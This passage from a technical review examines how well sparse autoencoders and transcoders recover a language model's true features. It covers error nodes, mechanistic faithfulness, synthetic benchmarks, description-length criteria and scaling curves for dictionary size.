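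Error nodes can also carry information that a particular task needs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites an earlier experiment in which removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing those of attention and the MLPs did less damage. Researchers later examined the residual-stream errors in Gemma 2 2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which need a plural verb next. When they replaced nearly all the error nodes at the last word with their averages, the circuit kept only 13% of the model's performance. Restoring the 25 most important latents in layer 18 or 19 raised this to about 80%. The errors in earlier layers apparently help compute those latents. Removing the errors may instead disrupt later layers by giving them unfamiliar inputs, regardless of what information the errors contain.

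In at least one case, leaving out the error improves predictions. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the network predicted text better with SAE reconstructions than with the original activations. The error was almost perpendicular to the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change affects the prediction loss most. To a first approximation, a perpendicular change should not affect the loss, but adding back the perpendicular part of the error raised it by 0.33. The gradient is therefore a limited guide to whether an error matters, and the error has to be tested at its actual size.

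### Mechanistic faithfulness

A dictionary can reproduce activations accurately and still compute them differently from the network. Researchers call a dictionary mechanistically faithful if it computes them the way the network does. Squared error does not reveal the difference on the inputs where it is measured, and neither do error nodes, which stay at their original values when a researcher changes something else in the network.

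Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by making the same change to the original 18-layer network and to the error-corrected replacement model, with attention patterns fixed in both. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 40%, compared with the CLT's 11.5% error in reproducing MLP outputs. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they predicted the direction of the effects slightly less accurately and the size much less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the replacement model holds the network's rescaling factors fixed.

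Attribution graphs still predict many effects reasonably well. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. But with attention fixed, direct effects are almost certain to agree with the graph. Knock-on effects, in which one latent changes a second and the second changes a third, are a more informative test.

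*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how sparsity can lead a transcoder to learn a different mechanism from the network's. The network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on varied data learns the same neurons. But when one input, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and zeros elsewhere, appears in 5% of the data, the transcoder learns a latent specifically for that input and adjusts the three ordinary latents so that they no longer respond to it. That input then activates one latent instead of three, which shortens the description of the activations. The network still computes each absolute value separately for that input, so the new latent describes a mechanism the network does not have.

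Olah proposes penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input changes each output. In the example, the correct table is diagonal because each output depends only on its own input, but the memorising latent makes the three outputs depend on one another. The penalty removed that latent, although it left some other latents slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real networks, where superposition probably adds small, meaningless entries to the table.

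Measurements on a real network suggest that the problem extends beyond toy models. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, the most active neurons alone matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as a full transcoder did. Most of the transcoder's agreement came from latents that closely resembled single neurons.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that CLTs can be unfaithful in another way. The sparsity penalty for a CLT latent depends on the combined length of all its decoder directions. If a latent writes equally strongly to nine layers, that length is only three times what it would be for one layer. A TopK design adds no penalty for writing to more layers. Sparsity can therefore favor an early latent that produces the results of later layers directly over a later latent that computes them from intermediate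 results.

The paper demonstrates this with a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from inputs of 1 or −1. The first layer checks whether each pair differs, and the second combines the two results. The trained CLT reproduced both layers perfectly with no active latents in the second layer, so it had replaced a two-step computation with a one-step lookup table. In GPT-2, CLTs also had over three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained for separate layers had similar numbers in every layer. This pattern fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2.

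In an online discussion, one reader asked whether the difference matters if a single layer can solve the task perfectly. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the network solved the task, and the network used two steps. Another reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. The published weights allow such a test. When a is 2, b is −1 and c and d are both 1, the network wrongly answers "true" because the large difference between a and b makes up for c and d being equal. Anyone who understood the two steps could predict that mistake, but a lookup table fitted only to 1 and −1 would not necessarily make it.

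The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalize each layer a latent writes to separately, so that nine equal directions incur nine times the penalty of one. A commenter who had tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. The remedy would also discourage the short paths that give CLTs their high replacement scores, including those that correctly represent a feature persisting through many layers.

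## Controlled experiments in which the true features are known

Researchers can build synthetic vectors from features they chose themselves and then check whether a dictionary recovers those features. They can't do this check on GPT-2, because its true features are unknown. If the shortest description of the synthetic vectors uses the wrong features, then a short description is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features in a real network.

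### The bounce

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. The test left open how many latents a dictionary should have when the true number of features is unknown. A dictionary that is too small misses features, and one that is too large splits them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* suggested counting bits to choose the size, and proposed defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations".

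They started with sparse vectors and used a random projection to squeeze them into 32 dimensions. Dictionary learning then had to factor the resulting table of vectors A:

A ≈ SD

Each row of D is a dictionary direction, and each row of S holds the strengths for one vector. The team measured the total information by sorting the entries of each matrix into a 100-bin histogram, taking the probability p of each entry from the histogram, and adding up −log₂ p. This total includes the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out.

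The team repeated this for many dictionary sizes and L1 penalties and plotted squared error against total information. Dictionaries with as many entries as there were true factors gave the best available trade-offs between error and information, and they also matched the true directions best. This is probably because a smaller dictionary has to approximate the missing factors with combinations of others, while a larger one requires sending more entries without reducing the error much.

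A network's activations may have no correct number of parts. If they formed a smooth cloud that every larger dictionary fitted slightly better, no dictionary size would stand out. Anthropic's team therefore thought a bounce in real data would be significant evidence for "real features", though they presented all this as preliminary.

No one appears to have published such a bounce for a language model. In a comment on the report by Sharkey and colleagues, Tristan Hume of Anthropic wrote that his team had found clear elbows in the loss on synthetic data but none yet on real data. As described earlier, Bricken and colleagues had little success with total information on a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth trade-off between sparsity and error, with no "bump" or "knee", and treats this as some evidence against a single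 correct decomposition. But that curve came from varying the sparsity penalty, so it does not rule out a bounce at some dictionary size.

The synthetic data may also have been unusually favourable. According to Hume, Anthropic had tried only uncorrelated, equally frequent features. If some features are thousands of times rarer than others, each new latent can represent a slightly rarer one, and the bounce could become less distinct even though the features are real.

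### Handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues report a similar bounce outside synthetic data, in their SAEs for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They compared SAEs with the same squared error on test images, 0.015, and rounded each non-zero activation to about 5 bits, which changed the error by only about 0.0001.

Narrow SAEs with many active latents had long descriptions because each image needed many activation strengths. Their latents were small fragments of digits or dense patterns. Wide SAEs with few active latents also had long descriptions because identifying the active ones took more bits, and many of their latents resembled whole digits from the dataset. An SAE between these extremes had the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could contribute to several digits.

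The true features of MNIST are not known, so this experiment cannot show that strokes are the correct answer. If description length is high at both ends of a range, it has a minimum somewhere in between, whatever the data contain. The experiment does show that the latents at that minimum can be parts that people recognise, at least when they judge a sample of latents by eye. These SAEs also describe the images themselves, so the result is not evidence about what a network computes.

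Leaving out the decoder is also riskier here than with a language model, because MNIST has only 60,000 training images. For a hypothetical SAE with 1,000 latents, 20 of them active, the simple formula gives about 300 bits per image. Sending the decoder at 8 bits per number would add 105 bits per image, so counting it could move the minimum towards narrower dictionaries.

### Two toy cases in bits

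Ayonrinde and colleagues describe two small cases that can be checked by hand. In the first, features A and B are each present or absent, and each adds a fixed vector when present. An SAE can reconstruct the input exactly by giving each feature its own latent. It can also do so with three latents, at most one of which is active at a time: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both.

If p_AB is the probability that both are present, L0 is p_A + p_B with two latents and p_A + p_B − p_AB with three. L0 therefore favours splitting whenever A and B ever occur together. The description lengths, with H(p) for the entropy of an on-off latent, are

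two latents: H(p_A) + H(p_B)

three latents: H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB)

The second case is the earlier hierarchy of animals and birds. The table applies the formulas to invented probabilities.

| Case | Latents | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each on 20% of inputs, independent | A; B | 0.40 | 1.444 |
| | A alone; B alone; both | 0.36 | 1.511 |
| A and B each on 20%, together on 15% | A; B | 0.40 | 1.444 |
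| | A alone; B alone; both | 0.25 | 1.183 |
| Animals on 10%, birds on 2% | Other animal; bird | 0.10 | 0.544 |
| | Animal; bird, coded separately | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| | Animal; bird, coded as a tree | 0.12 | 0.541 |

When A and B are independent, choosing the shortest description avoids an unnecessary third latent for their combination. Adding that latent shortens the description once A and B occur together on about 8.7% of inputs (a correlation of roughly 0.3). Ayonrinde and colleagues regard this as a sensible rule for when a combination should have its own latent. But the rule gives the wrong answer if the network stores A and B as two correlated features.

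The difference in bits comes entirely from computing each latent's entropy separately and adding the results. A sender who knew how often each combination occurs could describe the strongly correlated case in 1.154 bits with either set of latents, since each set can be worked out from the other. The sum of entropies therefore favors latents that are close to independent, even though a network's features may not be close to independent.

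As claimed, a tree always has a shorter description than separate latents for birds and other animals. The tree's length, H(p_A) + p_A H(p_B|A), is the entropy of the three possible outcomes (bird, other animal, neither), and the two separate entropies cannot add up to less. However, the printed formula for the tree's L0 is wrong. It adds p_A to p_B|A, the probability of a bird given an animal, which gives 0.30 in this example. The correct sum is p_A + p_B, or 0.12. The error does not affect the bit counts.

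The tree's advantage shrinks quickly as features become rarer. It saved 0.12 bits with the earlier probabilities, where half of all inputs were animals, but saves only about 0.002 here. An ordinary SAE can't use a tree code. If it learns the natural pair, animal and bird, the separate entropies add up to 0.610 bits, the longest description of the three. Both L0 and description length therefore favour an ordinary SAE whose "animal" latent stays off for birds, a fault known as feature absorption.

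### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

In a harder test, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each vector by combining about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so a wrong dictionary size or sparsity could not explain a failure.

Besides TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the experiments included BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 latents per vector across a batch, so some vectors can use more than others. A Matryoshka SAE also requires the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct the vectors on its own.

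When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a second version, the feature frequencies ranged from about one vector in 16 to one in 316,000, which is closer to the long tail that researchers see in practice. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

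Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of 20 latents per vector, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The limit doesn't fit the data exactly, since each feature is present or absent independently and only about 9% of vectors contain exactly 20. They later call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simple setup, because on real activations TopK SAEs with randomly fixed parts did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

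Equal frequencies probably helped too. When every feature is equally common, leaving any one out adds about the same error, but when the frequencies have a long tail, leaving out a rare feature adds little. If the recovered features are exactly the most frequent ones, the 7% to 9% account for about 50% to 60% of all feature activations, and TopK's 43% for nearly 99% (these shares follow from the published frequency range). TopK's result is much better by this measure, though a researcher may be looking for a rare feature.

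It then seems odd that TopK explained only 71% of the variance, but the encoder may be part of the problem. Suppose every active feature has strength 1 and the encoder measures each feature along its true direction. In 100 dimensions, interference from 20 active features has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so around 40 inactive features would register above 1, the true strength of the active ones. An SAE could therefore have every direction right and still switch on the wrong latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) supports this explanation with synthetic tests that used dictionaries 4 to 16 times as wide as the activation vectors. With the dictionary held fixed, optimizing the strengths separately for each vector recovered the true strengths more accurately than the encoder did.

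### What the test implies for counting bits

Korznikov and colleagues did not measure description length, but their settings are enough for an estimate. With 7 bits per strength, the simple formula gives every SAE in the test

20 × (7 + log₂ 3,200) ≈ 373 bits per vector.

In the version with varied frequencies, all four designs also have the same explained variance, so the formula gives them the same score, although one recovers about five times as many features as the others. The entropy version of the formula might distinguish them, but it would favour that design only if the true features also gave the shortest code.

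At this level of error, they probably don't. A linear code of the kind used earlier for GPT-2 can leave 29% of the variance unexplained at a cost of at most

50 × log₂(1/0.29) ≈ 89 bits.

In the version where all features are equally frequent, specifying which true features are present takes 175 bits, not counting their strengths. Leaving out six of the 20 would give roughly the same 29% error, but specifying the other 14 would still take about 130 bits.

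The order reverses when the tolerance is strict. With 7-bit strengths, the true features take about 315 bits and leave almost no error. A linear code of that length still leaves up to 1.3% of the variance unexplained, and each halving of the error adds 50 bits. The true features have a clear advantage only at around 1% error or less, which is far below the error of the SAEs in the test. A bounce may be invisible in a language model for the same reason, if existing dictionaries are too inaccurate for the right one to give a shorter description.

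Results on more realistic synthetic data are mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including correlations and hierarchies. They trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than the network has features. The best latents detected their matching features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.97, so the vectors contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than the latents did.

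Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in this benchmark despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit reconstructed well but recovered features poorly. Matching pursuit picks the latent that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what remains, so it needs no separate encoder. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of matching pursuit rose while its match to the true features got worse. When directions overlap more, a flexible search has more ways to build a vector from the wrong ones. At equal L0 and dictionary size, a description length that includes reconstruction error would therefore be shorter for matching pursuit, even though its features are worse.

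Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance and had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true features, while Matryoshka came last with 77% and 0.31. In their results, better reconstruction went with better recovery of the true features. The two groups used different training settings and similarity scores, so it isn't clear which result would hold more generally.

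### When the limit on active latents is too low

When L0 is too low, an SAE with the correct dictionary can have a higher reconstruction error than one with an incorrect dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from 50 correlated features with orthogonal directions, with 11 present on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned all 50. Another trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and limited to five active latents.

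The trained SAE achieved lower error by mixing correlated features, and Mencattini and colleagues identified the same incentive to mix. For features that seldom occur together, the mixture is negative, so a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

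They object that MDL can't choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because the method compares SAEs with nearly equal error, and changing L0 changes the error. This is a fair criticism of the five-step procedure of Ayonrinde and colleagues, but a code that also counts the bits needed to correct the reconstruction can make the comparison. By the simple formula with 7-bit strengths, the latents take about 63 bits at an L0 of 5 and 139 bits at the correct L0 of 11. The features span 50 dimensions, so the 76 bits saved by the wrong SAE are enough to reduce its error to about an eighth. If the correct SAE's error is negligible, it gives the shorter description only when the allowed error is below about an eighth of the wrong SAE's original error.

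Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, which uses neither bits nor reconstruction error. Latents that mix the same features have similar decoder directions, so the average should be lowest when latents mix features least. In the synthetic data, the average reached its minimum at the true L0 of 11.

The closest result to a bounce in a language model also comes from this measure. It had a clear minimum as L0 varied for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Llama-3.2-1B, and a broad minimum on Gemma-2-2B. In both models, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs near that point did best at detecting known concepts with a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Raising L0 from 100 to 200 doubles the bits needed to encode the latents, so anyone comparing dictionaries without counting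 the accompanying fall in error would choose the one with the more mixed latents. The minimum indicates how many latents should be active at once, not how many features the network has. The researchers trust the measure more for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the exact value.

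## Whether scaling curves imply a natural number of features

If a network represented a fixed list of features, training larger and larger dictionaries might reveal how long the list is. On synthetic data, description length fell and then rose again at the right dictionary size, but language models have shown no such pattern so far. A fixed list could also affect reconstruction error, which might fall steadily until every feature had a latent and then stop, leaving a kink in the curve, or might level off at a plateau. Or a dictionary twice the size might have the same useful latents plus others that did nothing.

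### The measurements of 2024

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) applied scaling laws to dictionaries. Scaling laws, already common in language model training, predict loss from size, data or compute. The test case was a four-layer transformer, and the loss was squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. On a fixed dataset, the loss kept falling as dictionaries grew to several million latents.

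*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. With compute divided optimally between more latents and longer training, the loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of compute cut it by about the same percentage. The best number of latents grew with the compute budget, slightly faster than the best number of training steps. Because the best number depends on the budget, this result doesn't identify a right dictionary size for the network itself.

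Many of these latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the next and 65% in the largest. The number of live latents still rose, from about 1.0 million to 2.7 million to 11.7 million, so the growing dead share does not show that the network was running out of features. The dead share also depends heavily on training methods. With a different initialisation and an extra loss term, Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4.

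Their scaling law for GPT-4 gives the error for n latents, of which k are active:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, in proportion to n raised to the power −(0.017 + 0.042 ln k), which is −0.16 for k = 32. The second term does not depend on n, so it is irreducible error.

With 32 active latents, these coefficients imply a floor of 20% of the variance and a reducible part that falls from 16% with a million latents to 10% with 16 million. Halving the reducible part takes about 71 times as many latents. Reducing it to 2% of the variance, a tenth of the floor, would take about 340 billion. The plateau is therefore extrapolated from curves that were still falling.

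Gao and colleagues had not expected the error to have a floor, because an infinitely large dictionary could have a latent for every possible vector. To test their suggestion that part of the activations is noise, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2's activations. The exponent was 0.04 for the random vectors and about 0.26 for GPT-2's activations, so doubling the dictionary removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. The error on a mixture of the two would appear to have a floor, even if the error on the noisy part were still falling slowly.

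In any case, a floor is a level of error, so we can't infer the number of features from it. The same researchers found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach a given error, so the natural number of features, if there is one, probably grows with the size of the network.

### Later fits

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports scaling curves that follow plain power laws, with no floor, for text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole scientific abstract. The exponents range from 0.12 to 0.18 and rise with the number of active latents.

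*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists the errors of eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Fall from previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
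| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

The gains shrink gradually, with no kink in the curve. Part of this may be because all eight SAEs were trained on the same 300 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE trained on GPT-2 needs to converge grows roughly as n^0.6, so the largest of the eight should have had about 18 times as many tokens as the smallest.

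In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, measuring 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have dictionaries of only two sizes, which is enough to estimate a slope but not a floor. With 50 active latents, the exponent was high at the input, dropped in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through the layers. At that depth, it was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 formula's 0.18.

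Six layers have at least three sizes, so the researchers could fit a floor there. Three of those layers are in the 2B model, and their exponents were between 0.12 and 0.23 without a floor and between 0.38 and 0.40 with one. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the fit included a floor.

Zaher and colleagues also tried three other formulas, including a "soft knee" in which the curve changes around some characteristic dictionary size. At five of the six layers, the plain floor scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. This is close to a direct test for a special size, but their data preparation weakens it. Before fitting, they dropped points where the error rose with dictionary size or began to fall faster, and a faster fall is what should happen near the end of a list of features. They dropped only 19 of 212 points, but mostly at the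 two largest sizes, where the end of a list would show first. The SAEs at those sizes were also the least fully trained. By the GPT-4 rule for convergence, a dictionary with a million latents needed about 60 billion tokens, but it was trained on 16 billion.

Zaher and colleagues attribute the floor partly to curvature. If activations lie near a curved surface, a sum of a few fixed directions fits it only approximately. They trained SAEs on 150 synthetic surfaces. A surface's dimension largely determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while its curvature was the better predictor of the error left at the largest size, 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

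In their appendix, they argue that curvature would leave some error even with infinitely many latents. This is hard to reconcile with the point that an infinite dictionary could contain a latent for every position on the surface. They conclude, more cautiously, that extra latents reduce this error only slowly at the sizes anyone can train.

### Countable features without a kink

A smooth curve doesn't show that a network has no definite features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model in which every feature is real and separate, but the curve is still smooth.

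Suppose each feature is either present at strength 1 or absent, the features have perpendicular directions, and each latent responds to a single feature. A feature without a latent adds an error of 1 whenever it occurs. With N latents, the best an SAE can do is to cover the N most common features. Now let the frequency of the i-th most common feature be

pᵢ = c / i^(1+α)

for some positive α. The remaining error is the total frequency of the features that have no latent. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

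p_(N+1) + p_(N+2) + … ≈ (c/α) N^(−α)

In the full model, each covered feature still adds a small sparsity penalty, which doesn't change the exponent. The error follows a power law with no kink, even though the features could be numbered one by one. Michaud and colleagues note that this fits an observation by Templeton and colleagues, whose SAEs acquired latents for concepts roughly in order from most to least common.

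The kink in the simplest picture comes from assuming that all features are equally common, as they were in Anthropic's synthetic data. The error then falls linearly as N grows and reaches zero when N equals the number of features.

What if the frequencies follow a power law but the list ends after F features? This case is not in the paper, but the same integral gives

error ≈ (c/α) (N^(−α) − F^(−α))

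On logarithmic axes, this curve gets steeper as N approaches F. Its slope at any point corresponds to an exponent of α / (1 − (N/F)^α). With α = 0.16, the exponent would already be 0.52 when the dictionary had a tenth as many latents as there are features, so the steepening would begin well before N reached F. The GPT-2 and GPT-4 curves flatten instead. Either their dictionaries have far fewer latents than there are features, or noise, curvature and insufficient training hide the effect.

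A long list of features would also help explain what dictionaries miss, which researchers sometimes call "dark matter". Michaud and colleagues cite a 2024 note by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic for the idea that activations may contain an extraordinary number of very rare features. In the model, if α is 0.16 and the list is infinite, a dictionary with the million most common features misses about 10% of all feature occurrences, and one with the 100 million most common still misses about 5%, though each missing feature would hardly affect the error by itself. Rare features are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Engels and colleagues found a nonlinear part of the error that stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew.

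### When latents tile a continuous feature

Some features, called feature manifolds, may vary continuously in two or more dimensions rather than being on or off. The days of the week, for instance, seem to form a circle in GPT-2's activations. An SAE can cover a manifold with many latents that each respond to a small part of it. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slowly as they added latents, up to several dozen.

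This creates a competition. A new latent can go to a feature the SAE has not yet found, or it can divide a common manifold more finely. To study the choice, the researchers adapted a model by Ari Brill of how neural networks allocate capacity. If feature i has nᵢ latents, its loss when present is nᵢ^(−β), and the SAE minimises

p₁n₁^(−β) + p₂n₂^(−β) + … with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

At the best allocation, one more latent must bring the same benefit wherever it goes. The benefit for feature i is βpᵢnᵢ^(−β−1), and setting this equal for all features gives

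nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

When β is larger than α, γ is below 1 and the allocation spreads far down the list. The number of features found then grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^(−α), as it did for on-off features.

When β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, so the sum of i^(−γ) converges however long the list is. The most common features keep a fixed share of all latents. The nᵢ are then proportional to N × i^(−γ), and the last feature to get a latent is the one for which this product is about 1. Solving for i gives

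features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

The loss now falls as N^(−β). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large captures only five times as many features.

A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature was on-off, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the other 97% of its latents on the manifold. If β is 0.05, the 97-millionth latent on the manifold reduces the loss by 0.05 × (97 million)^(−1.05), relative to the manifold's frequency. That equals the frequency of roughly the 2.9-millionth feature, so the latent reduces the loss more on the manifold than it would on any rarer feature.

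Both regimes produce a power law, so we can't tell from an error curve alone whether a dictionary is finding new features or splitting those it had already found. The paper leaves open which regime real SAEs are in, because nobody knows α or β.

To estimate α, the researchers sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by frequency, measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, and suggested from these that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a slip, because the slope in their formula is −(1+α), so those slopes would make α negative and the frequencies in an infinite list would add up to infinity. They also warn that latents may not correspond one to one with features. Their other estimate uses the exponents that describe how language models improve with size, 0.07 in one study and 0.34 in another, but it assumes that an SAE's features are the same units that a network acquires as it grows.

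The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, SAEs kept improving up to at least 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05, below every estimate of α in the paper. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would for a feature that varies in strength, the SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The researchers consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

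Tiling should also give many latents nearly identical directions. In the Gemma Scope SAEs examined, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE checked further, those neighbours were dead. This is evidence against fine tiling of circles and other simple shapes. It is weaker evidence against tiling of larger manifolds, because 10,000 directions spread over a sphere in seven dimensions have nearest neighbours with cosine similarities of only about 0.96 or below.

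### The size that description length favours

Gao and colleagues warn that comparing squared error across dictionary sizes is unfair, because a larger dictionary lets more information through. A two-part code corrects for this by including the bits needed to describe each direction in the total description length. The derivation below combines those bits with the on-off model.

A latent earns its place if it saves more bits than its direction costs to send:

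frequency × tokens × bits saved per use > bits for the direction

A direction in GPT-2 has 768 numbers, which take 12,288 bits to store at 16 bits each. If a latent saves 20 bits whenever it is active, it has to be active at least 615 times to offset those bits. Over 300 million tokens, that is about once per 490,000 tokens. A latent that is active once per 10 million tokens, just often enough to count as alive, would be active 30 times and save 600 bits, about 5% of the bits needed to store its direction.

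Write T for the number of tokens, s for the bits saved per use and C for the cost of a direction. With pᵢ = c / i^(1+α), the last latent worth sending is the one for which cTs / i^(1+α) equals C, so

best dictionary size = (cTs / C)^(1/(1+α))

The table uses the figures above and sets c to 1, which means that the most common feature is present on every token.

| Tokens | Best size, α = 0.5 | Best size, α = 0.16 |
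|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 6,200 | 80,000 |
| 3 billion | 29,000 | 580,000 |
| 30 billion | 134,000 | 4.2 million |

These sizes depend on the amount of text as well as on GPT-2. The network is the same in every row, but the best dictionary grows with more text because rare latents have more chances to save the bits needed to describe them. If a researcher found a minimum in description length for a language model, it would be worth checking whether the minimum moved when the amount of text changed. A minimum that didn't move would be much better evidence of a natural number of features.

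The formula treats the saving as constant, but a latent's name gets one bit longer each time its frequency halves. The dictionary therefore grows a little more slowly than in the table, and stops growing once naming a latent takes as many bits as it saves. If the saving is 20 bits at one use per 490,000 tokens, it reaches zero at about one use per 500 billion tokens. The dictionary is then finite even for unlimited text, but its size depends on how many bits it takes to correct for a missing feature, and therefore on how much error the researcher is willing to accept.

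Including the bits needed to specify each direction in the description length doesn't prevent tiling either. If bits saved are proportional to the fall in loss, the best number of latents on a manifold grows as T^(1/(1+β)). When β is below α, this number grows faster than the number of features found.

The length of the network's own description also limits how many unrelated features it can specify. GPT-2's weights take 1.98 billion bits at 16 bits each, enough to specify about 160,000 unrelated directions at the same precision. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 2 million latents on one of its layers. Most of those latents' directions must be related to one another, need less precision, or owe some of their detail to the SAE's training text and random initialisation. The last possibility fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that only about 22,000 latents of a million-latent transcoder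 reappeared in a second run.

### Latents that split or go missing

The remaining test is whether the latents stop changing as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their experiments test completeness and atomicity.

Stitching tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete by adding latents from a larger SAE to it. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the new latent can only replace existing ones. Cosine similarity predicted the outcome fairly well, and latents with no counterpart in the smaller SAE above 0.7 similarity tended to lower the error.

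Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no such counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary had missed something, rather than just represented it more coarsely.

However, missing latents are not evidence against a fixed list, because the on-off model predicts that a smaller dictionary will leave out the rarer features. Splitting is a bigger problem for the idea of natural units. Bricken and colleagues had found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Leask and colleagues also found latents in larger SAEs that each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if the larger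 SAE had combined them. The incentive to combine latents is the same as in the toy example with features A and B, where a latent for the combination lowers L0.

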